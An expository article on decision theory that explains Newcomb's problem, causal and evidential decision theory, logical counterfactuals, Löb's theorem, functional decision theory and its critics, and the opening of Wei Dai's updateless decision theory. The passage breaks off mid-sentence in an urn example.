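# Updateless decision theory and logical counterfactuals: how an agent reasons about its own outputs

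## Choosing when your choice has been predicted

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Updateless decision theory is a branch for agents whose surroundings contain a copy, simulation or forecast of themselves. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009, and it developed alongside two close relatives, timeless and functional decision theory, in forum posts and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Agents that follow these theories choose by asking what would happen if their own reasoning reached a different conclusion. The question is hard to make precise because a fixed program's reasoning can reach only one conclusion.

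In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, a program with source code S. It receives an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Answering "run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what S should be in the first place. Dai instead considers the consequences of S returning Y on input X rather than some other string Z. One immediate consequence is that any program that calls S on X as a subroutine gets Y back. Other consequences are purely mathematical. If a second program S′ always gives the same output as S, the choice of Y also determines what S′ returns, even in a world where nothing ever calls S. If S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, the choice determines that bit. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

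A Predictor here means anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast, copy or simulation of the agent's decision procedure, such as a shrewd psychologist or a second computer running S. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. If there are two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies. If there is only one possible observation, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, as in the oldest and most disputed example.

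### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A Predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

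| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick imagined a being whose forecast is almost certainly right. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a Predictor with a record of 99% correct forecasts. That figure will do here, but high overall accuracy doesn't by itself show that a Predictor has any skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a Predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, and anyone who takes only one box finds it empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules this out by requiring the Predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two.

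With that settled, one way to evaluate an act is to treat it as evidence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on which, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest. Its general formula, which Armendt takes from Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, weights each possible state of the world w by its probability conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(A, w)

Here u(A, w) is the utility of doing A in state w, and dollars can stand in for utility. The two relevant states are a full and an empty opaque box, so:

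V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT favours one-boxing even if the Predictor is only slightly better than chance, and by a wide margin if the Predictor is reliable. If the Predictor's accuracy is R, the expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000R and that of two-boxing is 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, so one-boxing is better when R exceeds 0.5005.

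Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected physical effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In the version that Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper later made public, the conditional probability P(w | A) gives way to the probability of a conditional, P(A > w), where "A > w" means "if the agent were to do A, then w would obtain":

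U(A) = Σ P(A > w) × u(A, w)

The Predictor filled the box before the agent chose, so the choice has no effect on it. Call the probability that the box is full q. It is the same number whichever act the agent considers:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes gives an expected payoff exactly 1,000 higher than taking one, for every value of q. Other versions of CDT also recommend taking both. For example, David Lewis's version averages over complete accounts of how outcomes depend causally on the act, weighting each by the probability it had before one supposed the act.

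Suppose an agent is nearly certain it will take both boxes. It should think the opaque box is probably empty, with q at about 0.01. CDT and EDT then give the same value for taking both boxes, about 11,000. They differ only on what the agent would have got by one-boxing, which is about 10,000 according to CDT and 990,000 according to EDT.

Philosophers have disagreed since Nozick about which figure is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the most common objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can accept that a person who expects to meet the Predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that actually taking one box is a mistake. They also have a good argument against EDT. A medical condition might cause both an attractive habit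 and an illness, without the habit affecting the illness. An agent that gives up the habit because it would be evidence of the illness loses a pleasure without improving its health.

Fifty-seven years after Nozick, Neal still finds no consensus and blames the vagueness of the story. He describes Predictors that could be built today, which use statistical patterns among people to predict with modest accuracy, and argues that anyone facing one should take both boxes. He thinks nearly perfect accuracy is possible only if the Predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the participant then cannot tell whether he is the person or the simulation. If he is the simulation, his choice helps to fill the box, so CDT also favours taking one box. This is an attractive way to dissolve the puzzle, but it does not cover every Predictor of a program. A Predictor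 that has the source code of S might work out the output by a mathematical argument without running S, and then there is no simulation that the agent could be.

### When the other act is impossible

The case of a program also brings out a difficulty that the human version hides. Make the Predictor perfect, write 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both boxes", and the entire problem fits in a few lines:

```
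def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if S(X) == 1 else 0   # the forecast
    if S(X) == 1:                          # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Suppose S is deterministic and returns 1 on X, so that world() returns 1,000,000. Most people who read the code will say that world() would have returned 1,000 if S had returned 2 on X. Neither of the standard theories gives that answer in a satisfactory way.

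CDT changes the choice but holds the forecast fixed, which gives 1,001,000. This calculation requires the same program, on the same input, to return 1 on one line and 2 on another. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, raise the same objection using a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The CDT calculation includes the impossible case where one agent defects while its double cooperates.

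EDT has a more abrupt problem. A conditional probability P(w | A) is P(w and A) divided by P(A). If the agent's beliefs include a full description of S and all that follows from it, the probability that S(X) = 2 is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Adding a little noise avoids this, such as a small chance that a cosmic ray strikes the hardware and flips the output. But then the expected utility of taking both boxes becomes the expected utility of having damaged circuits. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best available act only if a cosmic ray hit it, and so counts the other bad consequences of being broken against that act.

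Ordinary logic does not help either. In it, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The sentence "S(X) = 2" is false in the way that "7 + 5 = 13" is false, so "if S(X) = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "if S(X) = 2, then world() = 5,000,000". To derive the second sentence, start from the fact that S(X) = 1 and suppose that S(X) = 2. Then 1 = 2, so 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by 4,000,000 gives 0 = 4,000,000. Since world() = 1,000,000 + 0, it follows that world() = 5,000,000. Logicians call the rule that everything follows from a contradiction the principle of explosion. An agent that used such sentences to compare its options could derive a very good or very bad outcome for any act it was not going to take. The bad predictions are called spurious counterfactuals, and they cause a good deal of trouble later on.

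Philosophers have a better account of everyday conditionals. On Stalnaker's analysis, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the nearest possible world where I strike it. But there is no possible world where S(X) = 2. By convention, the analysis then counts every conditional that begins "If S(X) = 2" as true, which is the same result ordinary logic gives.

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. People do seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe it is false, but nobody has proved this. The conditional "if P = NP were true,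 the cryptography that protects the internet would fail" seems sound now, and it would still seem sound after someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though its "if" part would then be known to be impossible.

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a computation had an output other than the one it has. If an agent is deterministic, every claim about what would follow from an act it does not take is a logical counterfactual. A satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals would make "if S(X) were 2, world() would return 1,000" true and "if S(X) were 2, world() would return 5,000,000" false. It would also have to determine what else would change if S(X) were 2. A perfect copy of S would also return 2, and 7 + 5 would presumably still be 12, but intuition soon stops giving clear answers about programs that resemble S without being copies, or forecasts that rest on a rough model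 of S. Soares and Fallenstein came to doubt that any satisfactory general method exists. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, still lists logical counterfactuals as an open problem. Both functional decision theory and updateless decision theory depend on them. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An agent following updateless decision theory picks what is best according to its prior beliefs, before taking its observations into account.

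### What arithmetic can prove about a program

Several attempts to evaluate these claims rely on formal proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include an induction axiom for every formula, which states that if the formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means that some proof in PA ends with φ.

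PA is about numbers, but numbers can encode sentences, proofs and programs. "S returns 1 on input X" can therefore be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If S does return 1, PA proves this sentence, because a record of the run can be turned into a proof. PA then also proves that S(X) is not 2. The same encoding gives a formula for "some number encodes a proof of φ in PA", usually abbreviated □φ and read as "φ is provable".

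A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods, while an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, by the principle of explosion. A true sentence may also have no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives Kurt Gödel's example, a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in PA". PA has no proof of this sentence, which is why it is true.

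If PA is sound, then □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true for every sentence φ. One might expect PA to prove all these harmless-looking sentences. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it proves hardly any of them:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. Löb also showed that PA proves this theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

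An example comes from the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a primer by Patrick LaVictoire. Assume that PA is consistent, so it does not prove "2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, it also does not prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". Because PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, this conditional is equivalent in PA to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". So PA cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

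In the primer's introduction, as reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), LaVictoire explains that Löb's theorem bears on decisions because it shows, in a simple form, the circularity that arises when a program reasons about a world that includes its own output. Ordinarily, finding a proof of a sentence does nothing to make it true, but it can when a program searches for proofs about its own behaviour and acts on what it finds. Suppose S returns 1 whenever it finds a proof that S(X) = 1, and let φ be the sentence S(X) = 1. Then □φ → φ may hold by the program's design, and may be provable in PA from the program's code. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ itself, which may or may not be welcome, depending on φ.

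### Not knowing the world and not knowing the sum

So far the agent has either known S(X) or been able to prove it. An agent that is still deciding can do neither. It faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that are settled but not yet computed. *Embedded Agency* describes a character called Alexei who plays a video game. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is uncertainty about the world, but for any given game he knows exactly which button presses lead to which pictures. A real player would be logically uncertain about this, even with the game's complete code. Similarly, the millionth decimal digit of the square root of 2 can be found by computation alone, while finding out whether a coin under a cup shows heads requires observing the world.

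Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about logical facts. It gives every mathematical truth probability 1 and every mathematical falsehood probability 0, including those nobody has worked out yet. When the agent is a program, Newcomb's problem involves both empirical and logical uncertainty. The agent may be unsure whether the Predictor has the right source code, which is a question about the world, and what that code returns on X, which is a logical question the agent is settling as it deliberates.

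Dai's original algorithm uses a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that takes each candidate output Y and returns probabilities for how the programs the agent cares about would run if S returned Y. The agent then picks the output with the highest expected utility. Dai did not specify how the subroutine works, and he called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. If such probabilities were available, they would avoid the division by zero, because an agent that has not finished its reasoning can give "S(X) = 2" a probability of, for example, 0.3 and ask what would be likely on that supposition. But nothing yet guarantees that the answer will be 1,000 rather than 5,000,000. The remedy also fails if the agent works out that S(X) = 1 before it acts, because it must then set the probability of S(X) = 2 back to zero.

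## Putting the decision procedure into a causal graph

Causal decision theorists use causal graphs to reason about what would happen if something were different. Two theories adapt these graphs to suppose that a computation has a different output. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, and he and Nate Soares later built functional decision theory (FDT) on the same idea. Both theories add a node for the output of the agent's decision function, and the agent chooses by setting that node instead of the physical act. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached the idea independently.

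In Judea Pearl's formulation, a causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for computing each variable from those that point to it. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one deletes the arrows into it, sets the value and recomputes everything downstream. All other variables keep their original probabilities. Pearl writes this operation as do(variable = value). CDT picks the act a with the highest expected payoff under do(Act = a), while FDT picks the a with the highest expected payoff under do(Output = a).

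For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares give an FDT agent a graph that comes to this:

```
Output                -> Act
Output, Accuracy      -> Forecast
Forecast              -> Opaque box
Act, Opaque box       -> Payoff
```

"Output" is what the agent's decision function returns in this situation. "Accuracy" is a chance variable that determines whether the forecast matches the output, with probability 0.99, or is its opposite.

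1. It sets Output to "one box". Act becomes "one box", the forecast becomes "one box" with probability 0.99, and so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is $990,000.
2. It sets Output to "both boxes". Act becomes "both boxes", and the opaque box is now full with probability only 0.01. The expected payoff is $11,000.
3. It returns the output with the higher figure, "one box".

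A CDT agent can use almost the same graph, but it sets Act. This deletes the arrow into Act and doesn't change the forecast, so the agent still takes both boxes.

FDT gives the same figures as EDT did earlier, but the agent calculates them without conditioning on its act. It can therefore be certain that it will take one box and still evaluate taking both, whereas EDT would divide by zero. The graph also prevents the agent from deriving absurd payoffs such as $5,000,000, because setting Output to "both boxes" contradicts nothing else in the graph. The graph doesn't include the calculation that makes the function return "one box", and even if it did, setting Output would delete any arrow from that calculation to Output.

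An agent that is nearly sure it will take one box is also nearly sure that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, because it can take both boxes only if its decision function returns "both boxes", and in that case the Predictor would probably have forecast it. When the agent imagines acting differently, it also imagines the function's output being different, which doesn't require believing that a signal travels back in time.

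The full label of the Output node includes the agent's own beliefs and graph, so the graph contains a variable whose name describes the graph. This circularity is harmless because Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself, and the agent needs only a name for its output, not the value, to begin comparing options.

### Subjunctive dependence

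The arrow from Output to Forecast needs justification, since the agent's choice does not physically affect a forecast made yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. A Predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. Errors weaken the dependence without removing it, as when a cosmic ray might corrupt a calculator's display.

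Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display, and it also depends subjunctively on it, because she would write something different if the display were different. But subjunctive dependence can hold without any causal link. Two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to some of the same historical events, but their agreement doesn't require a common cause, since the calculators of humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also agree. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly describes the relation as one in which implementations of the same function have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

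Correlation is weaker than dependence. The calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but neither's colour depends on the other's. If the Paris calculator were green, the Tokyo one would still be pink.

Yudkowsky's 2010 argument shows why this matters for decisions. In it, a CDT agent will face both Newcomb's problem and a version of the earlier medical case, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Before the Predictor makes the forecast, the agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box. But it would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even before any cancer develops, because its chance of cancer would stay the same. So by CDT's own standards, a Predictor and a lesion are different kinds of thing. In an FDT agent's graph, the forecast depends on the output of the decision procedure and the lesion does not, so the agent takes one box and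 smokes.

A blackmail case separates FDT from EDT more cleanly than the smoking case, which requires an agent that is oddly ignorant of its own desires. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible and honest Predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter, which asks for $1,000, if and only if either there are no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she would refuse. Once she receives the letter, paying proves that the house is sound and refusing proves that it is infested, so EDT tells her to pay. In the FDT graph, her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, her expected loss is 1,000,000t if she is someone who refuses and 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) if she is someone who pays, because she then also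 hands over $1,000 whenever the house is sound. FDT therefore tells her to refuse. CDT does too, since paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

### Who draws the arrows?

All these calculations take the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that turns an agent's beliefs into what it should believe supposing some mathematical sentence is true, even if the sentence is false. They do not know how to define one, so they require a graph that already shows how changing one logical variable affects everything else. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for arrows that begin at a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

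They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody has settled the conjecture, whereas an FDT agent may already know its own output.

Soares and Fallenstein tried the graphical approach on their Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the graph has a single node for the shared algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions, setting that node to "cooperate" yields 2 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

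The hard part is constructing such a graph. An accurate model of the world would describe transistors or molecules, with nothing labelled "algorithm", so building the graph requires recognising when two pieces of hardware run the same program. This may be easy if the opponent's code is a character-for-character copy of the agent's, but Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if someone has written it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so any method that never wrongly matches two programs will miss some disguised copies. An agent that misses one will treat its opponent's action as independent of its own and defect against a copy of itself.

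Finding every copy would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent isn't a copy. If the graph joins only copies, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p, and the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. The graph they want makes the opponent's act depend on the agent's algorithm and on a random variable. On that graph, the figures are:

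cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperation is now better, and remains so as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. Adding one arrow to the causal graph switches the same agent from defecting to cooperating in the same game.

This opponent's rule at least refers to the agent, but other programs may correlate with the agent's algorithm without referring to it. For example, they may solve the same problem by a slightly different method, or act on a crude model of what the agent will do. Soares and Fallenstein have no account of how a change at one logical node should spread to these programs.

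The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds a similar gap within a single agent. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether the agent, when it supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem, may hold B′ fixed in the second. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. He also doubts that beliefs revised this way are still coherent probabilities, since the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. He would prefer to suppose something possible.

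Soares and Fallenstein point out that a complete solution would make the graph redundant. Anyone who knew how supposing S(X) = 2 affects every other program could apply that knowledge to the environment program and read off the payoff.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent with a correct graph must still decide how to use its observations. Derek Parfit described an agent dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to town if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent doesn't pay because it has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

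In an FDT graph, the driver's decision hangs from the agent's output. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, the expected losses are:

pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

But an agent that has to decide whether to pay is already in town. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* examines what this implies for the do-operation. In an ordinary causal graph, nobody can have observed anything downstream of an act not yet taken, because it lies in the future. In the hitchhiker's graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the agent has observed it. One must therefore decide whether to forget such observations before computing the consequences, as well as whether to delete the arrows into the output node. This gives four possible operators. The post makes rescue worth 1,000 and payment cost 1. Assuming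 that the driver is nearly but not quite infallible, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incoming arrows | Option 1: pay 999, refuse 1,000; refuses | Option 2: pay 999, refuse 0; pays |
| Keep incoming arrows | Option 3 (EDT): pay 999, refuse 1,000; refuses | Option 4: pay 999, refuse 0; pays |

Only forgetting makes the agent pay, unless it has separately committed to ignoring what it observes. Deleting the incoming arrows makes no difference here, but it does in a logical version of the termite letter. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether it dies. The agent burns the money under option 4, where doing so still counts as evidence of a longer life, but not under option 2. The post doesn't choose between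 the two options, but adds that option 4 seems more likely to make an agent cooperate with distant strangers merely because their choices correlate with its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the verdict on the hitchhiker problem in a slightly different way. Their agent uses its observation to select which node to set, in this case "my output on finding myself in town". It then works out the consequences without conditioning on that observation, so its beliefs leave open whether the driver stops.

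*Operationalizing FDT* also tells the agent never to change its probabilities in response to observations, for a reason unrelated to hitchhiker problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent wakes once or twice, with no memory of the other waking. Under one common rule, the agent assigns 2:1 odds to the two-waking outcome because it contains twice as many wakings. If the agent also reasons that accepting a bet now means accepting it at both wakings, it counts the extra waking a second time and bets at 4:1. FDT shares this problem with EDT because setting an output node changes every instance of the agent at once. Refusing to update removes the double count, though *Operationalizing FDT* calls it unfortunate that FDT has to give up such a basic operation.

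The post then addresses what makes one logical fact a cause of another. It starts from conditional independence, the usual basis for causal inference. If A affects C only through B, then someone who already knows B learns nothing more about C by learning A. Such patterns in a set of probabilities narrow down the graphs that could have produced them. The post gives three ways to find these patterns among logical facts.

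One way to work out how mathematical facts connect in the graph is to use the agent's own world model. An agent that is uncertain about mathematical facts can assign them joint probabilities and check which are independent. This fails for facts it already knows, because a fact with probability 1 is independent of everything. The agent then needs to return to its earlier uncertainty without forgetting how the facts are related, and the post suggests only makeshift ways to do this, such as rewinding to a stored past state.

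Another option is to use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Its earlier stages would supply the states of ignorance.

The remaining proposal defines dependence by proof length rather than ignorance. Two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, which means roughly that the proofs share some reasoning. The post proposes extending this measure to heuristic arguments, since people rarely need a full proof to be confident of something. A reader asked how the measure could capture negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. Another reader replied that a proof of A can never make B harder to prove, which seems to concede that the measure can't capture it.

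The post acknowledges another problem with relying on independence, which is that several graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different effects of setting a variable. With only two variables, the agent's output and the forecast, an arrow in either direction fits any probabilities. An agent that drew the arrow from forecast to output would take both boxes. The post expresses hope that realistic graphs have enough structure to settle the direction. Its method starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then checks and revises, so the choice of graph still depends a good deal on intuition.

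### Are the verdicts wrong?

Some philosophers think that FDT recommends foolish actions even when it uses the right graph. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows why. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment from an agent that would refuse. An agent that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent that would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average and FDT would recommend paying.

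In rare cases, the blackmailer mistakenly targets an agent that refuses to pay. The program is then already running, and $1,000 would stop it, but under FDT the agent should still refuse and lose $1,000,000.

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls such recommendations "insane". In his version, the blackmailer wants a single dollar, and the agent is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again, so refusing sends no useful signal. The agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement right from premises the other would accept.

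William MacAskill's Bomb case is more extreme. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents it, the last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. A Predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put it there if and only if it forecast that she would take the right box on seeing a bomb. In MacAskill's story the right box is safe but costs a fee. FDT recommends the left box even though she can see the bomb in it, because an agent whose output is "left" almost certainly finds no bomb there and saves the fee. Even a fee of one cent outweighs a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, unless the agent values its life at more than 10²² dollars.

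Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge a decision procedure by how its users fare. If a million agents face the blackmailer above and all follow FDT, about 900 of them lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in total. If they all pay, they lose $1 billion in total. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They also hold that an FDT agent would not want to replace its own procedure.

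Schwarz accepts the arithmetic but disputes the comparison. Among agents holding the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, though he says he cannot prove this test is better. He also points out that an engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to leave it alone.

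Death in Damascus is harder for CDT because the agent does badly by its own beliefs about its current situation. Death, a perfect Predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city the agent chooses. Fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on its own output, sees that it will die either way, and stays in Damascus to save the $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay would rather flee, and one that expects to flee would rather stay. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer it, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. Using the coin would give it a 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent believes that it will certainly die without the coin, but it calculates its chance of survival as if Death's location were independent of its act. The result is at least 50% without the coin, so the agent refuses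 to pay. Schwarz denies that CDT, properly spelled out, gets this kind of case wrong.

Counting winnings also requires deciding which problems to include. In a LessWrong discussion, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a defender of FDT points out that one can make any theory lose by imagining someone who murders its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim superiority only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in the dilemma at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness, and one is hard to find. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, although the punishment depends only on actions. Causal decision theorists can also reply, as Schwarz notes, that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what is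 in a box, which the agent cannot affect.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) carries out the proposed test by having FDT, CDT and EDT compete directly in a simulation. He argues that we should adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility, whatever its metaphysics. A simulation can show which theory does well in a particular environment, but Schwarz and the defenders of FDT disagree mostly about which environment should count, and a simulation can't settle that.

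Schwarz gives another case where the appeal to success seems to count against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and lives better. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if every ancestor's choice matched exactly, each would have needed the same reason to accept misery, which leads to an infinite regress. Schwarz replied that he intends the match to be imperfect, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. One could answer that more of them get to exist, but then the test of how users fare has to count people who would never have been born.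 FDT's verdict also assumes that the father's and son's choices depend on the same node in the causal graph. The two men differ in temperament and knowledge, and FDT has no rule for how similar their reasoning must be for their choices to share a node.

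## Choosing a whole policy before looking at the evidence

Unlike FDT, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't depend on a graph that somebody has to draw. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent models the world as a list of programs and works out how they would run if it returned one output rather than another. It also keeps the same prior weights on those programs whatever it observes, so it will sometimes pay for a benefit it already knows it will never receive.

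### The 2009 algorithm

The designer of a UDT agent gives it a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each describes a way the whole universe might be, and some of them call the agent's own code, S. A program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs. The designer also supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of histories, one history per program. In the simplest case, what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The utility function then splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility for its history, and the weights serve as prior probabilities.

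When an input X arrives, the agent compares its possible outputs with the help of the "mathematical intuition" subroutine described earlier. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output Y as:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a combination of histories, and U(E) is its utility. M is the mathematical intuition, so M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. For each possible output Y, the agent multiplies M(X, Y, E) by U(E) and adds up the results over every E. It then returns the output with the highest total. Dai uses brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected utility as a placeholder until someone works out how to handle logical uncertainty.

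Dai calls an output's effects on programs that call S its computational consequences. Its logical consequences also include effects on programs that never call S, such as one that calls the equivalent program S′. When a Predictor uses its own model of the agent rather than calling S, an agent that considered only computational consequences would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

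The algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero when an observation rules it out. The agent may ignore a program only if that program never calls S on X and doesn't depend logically on what S returns for X. In ordinary situations, this gives the same answers as updating on the evidence.

### Bayesian predictions without an update

Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a confident mistake gets a very low score. The world-program takes a number that determines the order of the balls, and the agent gives equal weight to all 10! orders. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far.

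Suppose the first two balls are red. Only the orders that begin with two reds ever call S on the input "red, red", so the agent's answer makes no difference to its score in the others. It doesn't have to declare those orders impossible, since they add the same amount to the expected score of every answer. Among the orders that do matter, the next ball is red in three out of eight. The agent therefore chooses q to maximise:

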